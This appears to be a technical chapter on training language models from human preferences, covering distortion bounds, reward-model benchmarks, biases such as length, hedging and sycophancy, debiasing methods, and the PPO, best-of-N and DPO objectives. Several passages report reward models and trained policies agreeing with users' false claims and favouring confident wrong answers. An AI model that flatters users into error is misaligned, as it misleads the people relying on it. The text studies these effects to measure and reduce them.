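The table shows how the worst case grows when η is large. In the last column, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is limited, and the policy is compared with the best one within the same limit.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about η/2 | At least about η/2 |
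| Nash learning from human feedback | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| RLHF | At least about η, at most of order η² | Can grow exponentially with η |

Nash learning replaces the single score with a model of which answer wins each pair, and it has the best possible guarantee when each user supplies one comparison. The exact bound is (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)). If users choose the worst possible answer over the best in 1 per cent of comparisons between them, η is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34, so users get at least 43 per cent of the best average utility. The upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit is the square of the Nash learning bound, about 5.5.

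A population with a hidden minority shows why no method can do much better. Suppose η is still 4.6, and 18.7 per cent of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The rest give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.1. When the special answer is in a pair, the minority choose it 99 per cent of the time and the majority 39 per cent of the time, for an overall average of 50 per cent. Users are indifferent between the other answers, so every pair is evenly split and nothing in the data identifies the special answer. Its average utility is 0.187, against 0.081 for each of the others. If the list is long, a guess will nearly always miss it, giving a ratio of about 2.3.

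The cause is again the shape of the curve. A preference of 0.1 moves the probability of a user's choice 11 percentage points away from an even split, but a preference ten times as strong moves it only 49 points. Weak preferences therefore count for more than twice as much per unit of utility. The bound of 2.34 is the largest this imbalance can be when η is 4.6.

RLHF can do worse under a KL limit because an answer's score depends on which other answers it was compared with. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, in which most comparisons involve c. A large majority like c best and slightly prefer a to b, while a tiny minority love b. Because of that minority, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher score than a. If the starting policy almost never produces c, the KL limit prevents training from making c common. Training then favors b over a, even though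 almost everyone prefers a.

This case requires raters to compare mostly answers that the policy hardly ever gives. Developers often collect comparisons on answers from the model they are about to train, so the mismatch should be smaller. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the starting policy. They show that if developers choose the two answers in a pair in a correlated way rather than independently, no bound based on η holds for RLHF. These are worst-case results, so they do not measure how much utility any released model has lost.

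### Alternatives to a single score

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that reads two answers together and estimates the chance that a person prefers the first. They then look for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any rival policy. This can preserve disagreement that a single score hides. In one of their examples, the preferences of three groups of nearly equal size form a cycle in which the second answer beats the first, the first beats the third and the third beats the second. Without a KL penalty, RLHF always gives the same answer, and a tiny change in group sizes can switch it to another. Nash learning gives each answer about a third of the time.

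But Nash learning does not recover the strength of a preference. In the example with only A and B, it also chooses A, because A wins 53 per cent of the time. Training is more complicated too, because each update needs an answer from a rival policy as well as one from the policy being trained.

Siththaranjan and colleagues still score each answer separately, but they use a distribution instead of a single number. An answer that everyone rates as average gets a narrow distribution, and one that divides raters gets a wide one. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters were instructed to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They did not give the reward model the instruction behind each comparison. They also tested the reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful help.

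An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25.1 per cent of these prompts. The best distributional model reduced this to 13.4 per cent when the researchers judged each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution, but the rate was 32.1 per cent when they used the average. With the bottom 1 per cent method, the model agreed with raters about helpfulness 66.2 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the ordinary model's 68.2 per cent. Judging answers by their lowest plausible scores gives the least satisfied raters almost a veto, which is more appropriate for safety than for questions of taste.

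Developers could also collect better evidence about how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting numerical ratings by least squares recovers average utility, even with hidden context, but Christiano and colleagues found that people score less consistently than they compare. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out how many raters hold each kind of preference. Rankings like InstructGPT's already contain several comparisons by the same person, but the standard loss does not account for this. Developers would also need a new way to fit such data, because Gölz and colleagues prove that the η/2 lower bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning when each user makes several comparisons.

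If developers know which group a user belongs to, they can give different groups different answers. In the earlier example, giving the majority A and the minority B produces an average utility of 0.64, compared with 0.40 for the best single answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns one policy for many, possibly overlapping, groups. As data accumulates, the algorithm attains the best possible worst-case bound on distortion for every group at once. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

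Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The method requires developers to name the groups in advance and to know which group each user belongs to, both in training and in use. If a group makes up 1 per cent of users, developers need about 100 times as many comparisons in total to get the same precision for that group as for the whole population.

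Giving each group the answer it prefers also assumes that this answer is good for the group. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised rewards could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. People who share a misconception may also prefer answers that confirm it, and a policy that matched their preferences perfectly would give them those answers.

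## Testing a reward model for biases and removing them

Faults in a reward model are easiest to find before anyone trains a language model against it. Developers can measure its accuracy, score pairs of answers that differ in one irrelevant respect, and correct any faulty scores. But these checks cover only existing answers, and reinforcement learning produces new ones.

### Accuracy on unseen comparisons

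The simplest test is to hold some comparisons out of training and count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people chose. Disagreement among raters keeps this figure well below 100 per cent even for a perfect model. The test also can't detect a bias that the raters share, because a reward model that has learned the bias will predict their held-out choices better than one that hasn't.

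Benchmarks avoid this problem by settling the right answer in advance. *RewardBench* (2024) consists of prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Its harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of which are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. In five of its six domains, the reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones. Those domains are factuality, maths, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

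The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread in scores among the right answers. Otherwise, training would push a policy to prefer "red" over "green" more strongly than it pushed the policy to prefer right answers over wrong ones.

Reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one. Some of that drop comes from the format. A model that ranks the right answer above any single wrong one 90 per cent of the time would rank it above all three wrong ones only 73 per cent of the time if its errors were independent. The best model, which Skywork built on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 84.1 per cent. It scored 98.4 per cent at recognising answers that stay on topic, but only 66.3 per cent at recognising answers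 that follow precise instructions.

### Why accuracy doesn't predict the trained policy

Benchmark accuracy is a good predictor of a reward model's performance when developers use it only to choose among finished answers. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick from the same sets of 16 answers to questions on maths, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

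The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. These had been built on a different language model from the policy's, or trained on prompts unlike the ones used in PPO. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

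One reason is that accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap. In the simplest policy-gradient training, the push towards an answer equals its current probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score. If the policy's answers all score nearly the same, every push is tiny.

The Moon-landing policy from earlier gives a child's answer 10 per cent of the time, a lecture on gravity 30 per cent and a list of essay topics 60 per cent. Suppose reward model P scores them 0.1, 0.05 and 0, which is the right order, and reward model Q scores them 2, −1 and 0. Q wrongly puts the lecture below the list, so it gets only two of the three pairs right. The average score is 0.025 under P and −0.1 under Q, so the push towards the child's answer is 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.025) = 0.0075 under P and 0.1 × (2 + 0.1) =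 0.21 under Q. Q is less accurate than P but pushes 28 times as hard towards the best answer.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), by Razin and colleagues, proves a general version of this. If the starting policy's answers get scores with low variance, both the reward and the true quality rise slowly during training. The variance in the example is about 0.001 under P and 0.69 under Q. Multiplying all of P's scores by 30 would fix the problem here, but a single multiplier can't fix a reward model that separates answers well on some prompts and barely at all on others.

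The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give one policy's answers clearly different scores and another's almost identical ones, so the best reward model for one starting policy may be a poor choice for another. A benchmark that scores only a fixed set of answers from other models can't reveal this. But the theorem concerns the speed of training, so a developer can't use it to predict whether the policy will end up with a bias.

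### What a reward model inherits

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already been through post-training, and the reward model seems to keep some of the abilities gained there. When Malik and colleagues built reward models from several language models, those based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct judged maths better than those based on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Qwen's instruction-tuned models are also strong at maths. Reward models based on Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct differed too, although both language models were post-trained from the same base model.

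Biases vary with the starting model too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested three reward models that Skywork had trained with the same pipeline on different language models. The researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and checked whether each reward model favoured high confidence on the questions it could judge correctly. The rank correlation was 0.35 for the version built on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.18 for the one built on Qwen3 8B. Cleaning the preference data therefore doesn't guarantee the same behaviour on every starting model.

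Shared ancestry between a reward model and a policy can also affect the scores directly. According to Fein and colleagues, RewardBench 2 found that reward models rank answers from their own family of language models slightly higher on average. A policy from that family might then earn more reward without giving better answers. But PPO worked better when the policy and reward model shared a lineage, so choosing an unrelated reward model to avoid this bias can do more harm than good.

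### Five biases in five reward models

To tell a bias from a judgement of quality, an auditor needs pairs of equally correct answers that differ in one respect. Fein and colleagues wrote such pairs for length, uncertainty, position and agreement with the user, but measured style bias with a correlation instead. Besides the three Skywork models, they tested one that Malik and colleagues had trained at the Allen Institute for AI and an older, 2023 model built on DeBERTa, a small model. The table gives their results for three of the biases in per cent, except for the accuracy lost to hedging, which is in percentage points.

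| Reward model | Scores concise correct answer above wrong one | Scores long correct answer above wrong one | Accuracy lost when correct answer is hedged | Agrees with mistaken user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 24 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 31 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58 |

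To test for length bias, the researchers used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and they kept one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had the model rewrite the correct solution to be much wordier, averaging 477 words. An unbiased reward model would score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often with either version.

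DeBERTa had the familiar bias towards length. It performed at chance when the solutions were of similar length, but scored the correct one higher 84 per cent of the time when the correct one was padded. The four newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the models now gave correct solutions lower scores for being long. This cut the Allen Institute model's accuracy by 25 points, to little better than chance.

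These four models may not always penalise length, however. On RewardBench 2 their scores rose with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Longer answers may deserve higher scores on those prompts, or the bias may favour longer answers in some subjects and shorter ones in others. The matched pairs are needed because a correlation can't distinguish these explanations.

The test for uncertainty compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A direct correct answer should score highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. But hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, because the reward models often scored a direct wrong answer above it. On the maths questions, Skywork's Llama-based model scored a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one only 0.7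 per cent of the time. The Allen Institute model was an exception on one dataset, PlausibleQA, where it favoured the hedged wrong answer 63 per cent of the time.

Raters' dislike of uncertain answers is a likely source of this bias, but the reward model penalized hedging almost as strongly when it had ranked the answers wrongly, which is when hedging would be most useful.

To test for position bias, the researchers moved the correct option through places A to D in multiple-choice questions, and also listed the options in an ordinary sentence. DeBERTa was more accurate when the correct option came last, and the newer models were generally more accurate when it came first. In the sentence format, the Llama-based Skywork model had a 24-point accuracy gap between first and last place on maths problems but none on BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. Developers rarely train reward models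 on multiple-choice questions, so these gaps may matter less in practice than the length and hedging results.

The sycophancy test added "I think the answer is X" to the user's question. Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which the reward model had scored the correct answer highest when the user gave no opinion, so lack of knowledge couldn't explain the errors. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models scored it highest on 24 to 63 per cent of questions. When the user suggested the correct answer, they scored it highest on 60 to almost 100 per cent. The Allen Institute model would have ranked first in a test with only correct users, because it agreed with them most often, but it also had nearly the highest rate of agreement with mistaken users.

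Style is harder to isolate. The researchers calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers was under ten language models, then tested whether answers that were unusually probable under one model, compared with the rest, also earned higher rewards. The average correlation was weak, at about 0.1, but some were larger. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. A preference for the starting model's style does not fully explain this, since the reward model built on Qwen3 0.6B had a slightly negative correlation with Qwen3 0.6B's style.

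Fein and colleagues regard this correlation as a sign that style contaminates the reward. The evidence is weaker than for length or hedging because the answers also differed in content. If Qwen2.5 assigns high probability to good answers, even an unbiased reward model would show some correlation.

### Subtracting a bias from the score

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases without retraining the reward models. Their method changes a reward model's activations, the internal numbers its last layer uses to compute the score.

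To repair the bias against hedging, the researchers first ran many hedged answers through the reward model and averaged their activations at the last token. They did the same for the direct versions of the same answers. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction in which hedged answers differ from direct ones, and the researchers scaled it to length 1. Call this direction p and the activations of a new answer h. The amount of hedging the model registers in the answer is approximately p·h, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The repair removes that amount:

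h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the activations' entire component along p, an operation called projection. The score changes by −α(p·h)(w·p), where w is the last layer's list of weights. For example, if an answer extends 4 units in the hedging direction and each unit lowers its score by 0.5, hedging has lowered the score by 2 points, and projection restores them. To correct several biases, the researchers first made the directions perpendicular to one another and then removed each in turn.

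The repair worked well for length. The Allen Institute model's accuracy on long correct solutions rose from 56.2 to 75.5 per cent, while its accuracy on concise ones barely changed. DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 83.7 to 46.6 per cent. This fall also counts as a success, because DeBERTa couldn't judge the maths and its bias had happened to favour correct answers. But it also shows that removing a bias doesn't give a model the ability it lacks.

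The projection cut the average accuracy penalty for hedging from 22.6 points to nearly zero, but it removes the reward model's response to hedging in general, including the part that was justified. When the Llama-based Skywork model could identify the correct maths answer, it originally scored the direct version above the hedged one every time, as it should. After the projection, it did so only 60 per cent of the time.

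The strength of the projection also needs tuning. In the test with stated confidence, full projection raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen3 8B model. But it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based model, which had been using confidence sensibly. With the projection strength α set to 0.5, the Llama-based model kept its original correlation of 0.35.

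Debiasing only partly removed position bias. On maths questions, DeBERTa's standard deviation across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, but the Llama-based Skywork model's stayed at about 7.7.

Sycophancy was harder to remove. Removing the direction for agreement raised the rate at which the Allen Institute model agreed with mistaken users on maths questions from 76 to 89 per cent. On questions it had got wrong by itself, its rate of accepting a correct suggestion fell from 96 to 28 per cent. Other models agreed less with mistaken users, but they usually also made less use of correct suggestions. A direction that separates agreement from disagreement contains no information about whether the user is right. A simple classifier trained on the activations to distinguish harmful from helpful agreement had an AUC ranging from 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance.

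A similar classifier detected style less accurately (AUC 0.66 to 0.85) than length or uncertainty (AUC often close to 1). Fein and colleagues infer that style is entangled with content in ways that no single direction captures. This evidence is less direct than the failed repair for sycophancy.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point after these repairs, but the researchers' formal test ruled out only losses of more than 5 points, about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard. The repairs also changed the scale of the scores. In one Skywork model, removing the length, position and uncertainty directions together shrank the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.0. Dividing all scores by four has the same effect on KL-penalised training as making β four times larger, so a developer who kept the old β would get much weaker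 optimisation.

### Whether the bias has gone or moved

Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one bias may redirect training towards another. Length, confidence and agreement are correlated with one another and with quality. If developers remove length from the score, the policy can still raise its reward through confidence or agreement.

The invented scores below show how this can happen. The reward model gives every answer 1 point and adds 2 for length and 1 for confidence. Both policies start from the same probabilities and train with β = 1.

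| Answer | Starting probability | Score | After training | Score without length bonus | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, hedged, correct | 40% | 3 | 76% | 1 | 30% |
| Short, hedged, correct | 40% | 1 | 10% | 1 | 30% |
| Short, confident, wrong | 20% | 2 | 14% | 2 | 40% |

The repair makes the score independent of length, as intended. But the length bonus had also been raising the score of a correct answer relative to that of a confident falsehood. Without it, the policy answers correctly 60 per cent of the time instead of 86.

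Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably show whether repairing a reward model will improve the trained policy or shift another bias. They construct four cases with the same reward model, repair and test answers but different starting policies, so every benchmark result is identical across the four. After training, one policy improves cleanly, another improves while a second bias shifts, a third fails to improve while a second bias shifts, and the fourth gets worse without any such shift. Even knowing the true quality of every test answer would not distinguish them. The cases are artificial, so the theorem does not establish how often repairs fail in practice.

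Developers can tell the four outcomes apart by training one policy on the original score and another on the repaired score, then comparing the quality and features of their answers. This works only for the features they chose to measure. It also requires an independent measure of quality, which developers often lack for the open-ended tasks where they use reward models.

To test the argument in real training, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against the Llama-based Skywork reward model. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same prompt relative to one another. Some runs had no length penalty, and others deducted 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

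| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence as a guide to correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Sycophancy didn't change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the damage.

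The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty has side effects, but substitution may not explain all of them. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. Some of that loss may come from pushing the policy to give shorter answers, regardless of any change in its confidence.

Published repairs can also work less well in use than they appear to. A method by Huang and colleagues fits a smooth curve to the relation between length and reward and subtracts it from the scores. Across answers to all prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, this cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer reward models all ended up penalising length. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than before the repair. On maths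 problems, the method made the Allen Institute model's picks 3.6 points less accurate.

Projection did better in the same test, where each reward model chose among 64 answers per question. The average strength of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on maths problems. Average accuracy on the maths problems rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa. On AlpacaEval, the Allen Institute model's picks got worse, winning 46 per cent of length-adjusted comparisons with its picks from before the repair.

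Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none gave enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it elsewhere. Twelve reported better policies but didn't track the other biases, and five showed quality falling in at least one setting. None measured how confident the trained policy had become. The researchers also analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit users whom the community had judged to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although it didn't measurably do so in the GRPO experiment.

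### Correcting the bias during training

Developers can instead try to stop the reward model from learning a bias. The most obvious way is to balance the data so that chosen answers aren't longer than rejected ones. This can overcorrect. Fein and colleagues found that models trained on curated data marked down long correct solutions. Balancing can also do too little. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary reward model on data in which the chosen answers were shorter on average (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). Its scores still correlated with length at 0.53 on a separate benchmark.

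An alternative called DIR uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. Mutual information is zero only when the two are independent, so unlike an ordinary correlation, it also detects curved and irregular relationships. Calculating it exactly is impractical for a large network, so DIR estimates an upper limit on it.

During training, a small second network learns to predict whether the chosen or the rejected answer is longer from the difference between the reward model's activations for the two. The reward model trains on the usual Bradley–Terry loss and a penalty for activations that let the small network predict length better than it could with shuffled labels. A weight λ sets the balance between the loss and the penalty. Training alternates between the two networks because the penalty is reliable only while the small network predicts well.

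DIR modestly reduced the correlation with length, from 0.53 to 0.47. The policies it produced improved more. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks after PPO with different rewards.

| Reward used in training | Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Starting from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No PPO | 62.8 | 55.7 |
| Skywork reward model, no length correction | 63.3 | 56.9 |
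| Penalty of 0.001 per token | 61.4 | 56.5 |
| DIR | 66.2 | 59.3 |

PPO with the simple length penalty cut the first policy's GSM8K accuracy from 84 to 76 per cent but slightly improved the second policy. This fits Lamparth and colleagues' point that the effect of a correction depends on the starting policy. DIR wasn't uniformly better either, since the first policy's score on a reading test fell from 66.5 to 62.0.

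Li and colleagues also tested formatting by adding examples to a dataset, about 2 per cent of the total, that falsely marked bold text or lists as better. An ordinary reward model trained on this data favoured bold text 89 per cent of the time and lists 92.5 per cent. Deleting the false examples brought both rates close to 50 per cent but lowered scores in all four RewardBench categories by 4 to 8 points, which is surprisingly large for such a small deletion. DIR also brought both rates close to 50 per cent but raised scores in three of the four categories.

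DIR's results on sycophancy apply to a much narrower problem than the one Fein and colleagues studied. Li and colleagues inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right" into some training answers, more often chosen ones than rejected ones. A reward model can learn to ignore this phrase without learning to tell when a user is mistaken. When the phrase appeared in 40 per cent of the examples, and in the chosen answer 70 per cent of the time, DIR raised accuracy from 82.6 to 88.6 per cent on test pairs where the worse answer contained the phrase.

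Correcting for length and this phrase together weakened each correction. The gain from DIR on the phrase test shrank from 6 points to about 2, and the correlation with length rose from 0.42 to 0.44, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary reward model. Overall accuracy was still highest with both corrections. The tests of the trained policies covered only accuracy, win rates and length, so they would not have revealed a shift towards overconfidence.

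### An audit before training

These results suggest the following procedure, several steps of which follow Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations. The same checks apply if developers instead correct a bias during optimisation, for example by penalising agreement.

1. Measure accuracy on held-out comparisons and on a benchmark with verified answers, and report each domain separately. A good average can hide a domain in which the reward model is close to guessing.
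2. Write pairs that change one feature while correctness stays fixed. Compare long correct answers with short wrong ones, and short correct answers with long wrong ones, because a reward model can err in either direction. Do the same for hedging, and test agreement with both correct and mistaken users.
3. Score several answers to each prompt from the policy that will be trained. Check that the scores vary enough to guide training, and measure correlations with length within each prompt.
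4. Apply a correction and repeat every test, including those for biases it wasn't meant to change. If the scale of the scores has changed, adjust β before comparing policies.
5. Run best-of-N sampling or a short period of reinforcement learning with the original and the corrected reward. Use at least two starting policies from different model families.
6. Compare the resulting answers for quality, length, confidence and sycophancy, using a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reward model. Keep the correction only if quality improves and no other bias gets worse, and publish the list of biases that were checked.

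## Training the language model against the reward

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to earn high scores without drifting far from where it started. For a single prompt, they look for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E[r(y)] is the average score of answers y drawn from π, and π₀ is the starting policy, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. The exact solution is the reweighting rule from the Moon-landing example. Under this rule, a mild preference among raters can become a near-certainty in the trained model.

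### The best policy under the penalty

The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers drawn from π, so the whole objective is an average of r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). Since r(y) equals β ln e^(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into one logarithm:

J(π) = −β × E[ln(π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)))]

The products π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Let Z be their sum, and define

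π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π* itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this derivation and credits the result to earlier work. The derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution over answers, which a real network can only approximate.

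### How a gap of 0.49 becomes 98 per cent

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the first answer against the second by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the first answer's score minus the second's.

In the example of the user with a mistaken belief, 62 per cent of raters' choices favoured agreement, and the reward model learned a gap of 0.49. If the starting policy agrees with the false claim 30 per cent of the time and corrects it 70 per cent of the time, its odds of agreeing are 30/70, or 0.43. When β is 0.5, training multiplies these odds by e^(0.49/0.5) = e^0.98 = 2.66. The new odds are 1.14, so the trained policy agrees with the false claim 1.14/(1 + 1.14) = 53 per cent of the time.

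| β | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Policy agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.43 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.63 | 0.70 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 2.66 | 1.14 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 11.6 | 4.97 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 134 | 57.6 | 98% |

Every row uses the same reward model, which accurately represents the raters' preference. But training pushes the policy towards the higher-scoring answer as far as the penalty allows, so once β falls below about 0.37, the policy agrees more than 62 per cent of the time, which is more often than raters preferred agreement. A larger β would limit this effect but also weaken whatever the reward model got right, so developers have to measure the point at which further optimisation does more harm than good.

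### Proximal policy optimisation

Z is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible answers of just ten tokens, so nobody can calculate Z and use it to compute the best policy directly. PPO instead approaches the best policy by trial and error.

After the reward model scores a batch of the policy's answers, the training software subtracts β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) from each score, which lowers the score of any answer that has become more probable than it was at the start of training. Another network, the value model, estimates the policy's expected adjusted score. The update makes an answer's tokens more probable if its adjusted score is above the estimate and less probable if it is below.

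In the example with β = 0.5, suppose a correction scores 0 and an agreeing answer scores 0.49. Before training the penalty is zero, so agreement has the higher reward by 0.49 and PPO makes it more frequent. Once the policy agrees 53 per cent of the time, the penalty on agreement is 0.5 × ln(0.533/0.3) = 0.29, which leaves an adjusted reward of 0.20. Corrections have become rarer, so they receive a bonus of 0.5 × ln(0.7/0.467), which is also 0.20. The adjusted rewards are now equal, so PPO stops changing the policy. If the policy agreed 60 per cent of the time, corrections would have the higher adjusted reward and PPO would make agreement less frequent.

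PPO reuses each batch of answers for several updates, although the policy that wrote them changes after the first. To keep those updates reliable, it ignores any further gain from a token once its probability has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20 per cent, in the favoured direction. This limits how far the policy moves on each batch. The limit resets with the next batch, so the KL penalty is still needed to control the total distance from the starting model.

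In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) stresses that RLHF, unlike supervised fine-tuning, optimizes whole responses and teaches the model which ones to avoid. This makes it more expensive. Training only approximates the optimal policy π*, because developers stop after a limited number of steps and the policy tries only a sample of answers. The same parameters also serve every prompt, so an update on one prompt changes the answers to others.

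### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling selects among the starting policy's answers without changing the policy's parameters. If every agreeing answer scores above every correction, the user receives a correction only when all N attempts are corrections, which happens with probability 0.7^N. The chance of an agreeing answer is therefore 51 per cent with two attempts, 76 per cent with four and 98 per cent with eleven. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work through the same calculation for two equally likely answers.

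Unlike the KL-penalised solution, best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If the scores for agreement and correction do not overlap, a gap of 0.01 between them would give the same percentages as a gap of 0.49, and so can do as much damage.

Researchers compare the two methods by how far each moves the policy. For best-of-N, they commonly took the KL divergence to be exactly ln N − (N − 1)/N, but Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound. With eleven attempts, the formula gives 1.49 nats, but the true figure is 1.09 for a policy with only two possible answers, as in the example. As N increases, the true figure never passes 1.20, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each answer is very improbable and N is small enough that answers rarely repeat, which is more typical of long texts.

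According to Beirami and colleagues, several earlier studies found that best-of-N sampling won more comparisons than KL-penalised reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence. Its drawback is that the model must generate N answers to every user request. Developers can avoid this by generating the N answers during training and fine-tuning the model on the selected ones, as Meta did for Llama 2.

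### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for π* and solve it for the score:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z

An answer's score is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the best policy makes it, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the constant, and with it the incalculable Z, cancels:

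P(A preferred to B) = σ(β ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π₀(B)))

Developers can now fit the policy to the comparisons with the same loss they would have used for a reward model. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly when the policy's implied scores rank the rejected answer higher.

In the example, raters prefer agreement 62 per cent of the time, so the loss is lowest when the difference inside σ is 0.49. That difference is β times the change in the log-odds of agreeing. With β = 0.5, the log-odds must rise by 0.98, which takes the policy from 30 per cent to 53 per cent, the same value that PPO was approaching. DPO therefore gives no protection against a bias in the comparisons. It also leaves developers without a reward model to audit before they train the policy, although they can calculate the implied scores afterwards.

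PPO and DPO share a target only in theory. PPO keeps generating new answers, and its reward model scores them even when they are unlike anything raters saw. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, so its effect on all other answers depends on how the network generalises. If raters unanimously prefer one answer in a pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy moves further from its starting point, and no value of β limits how far it can move.

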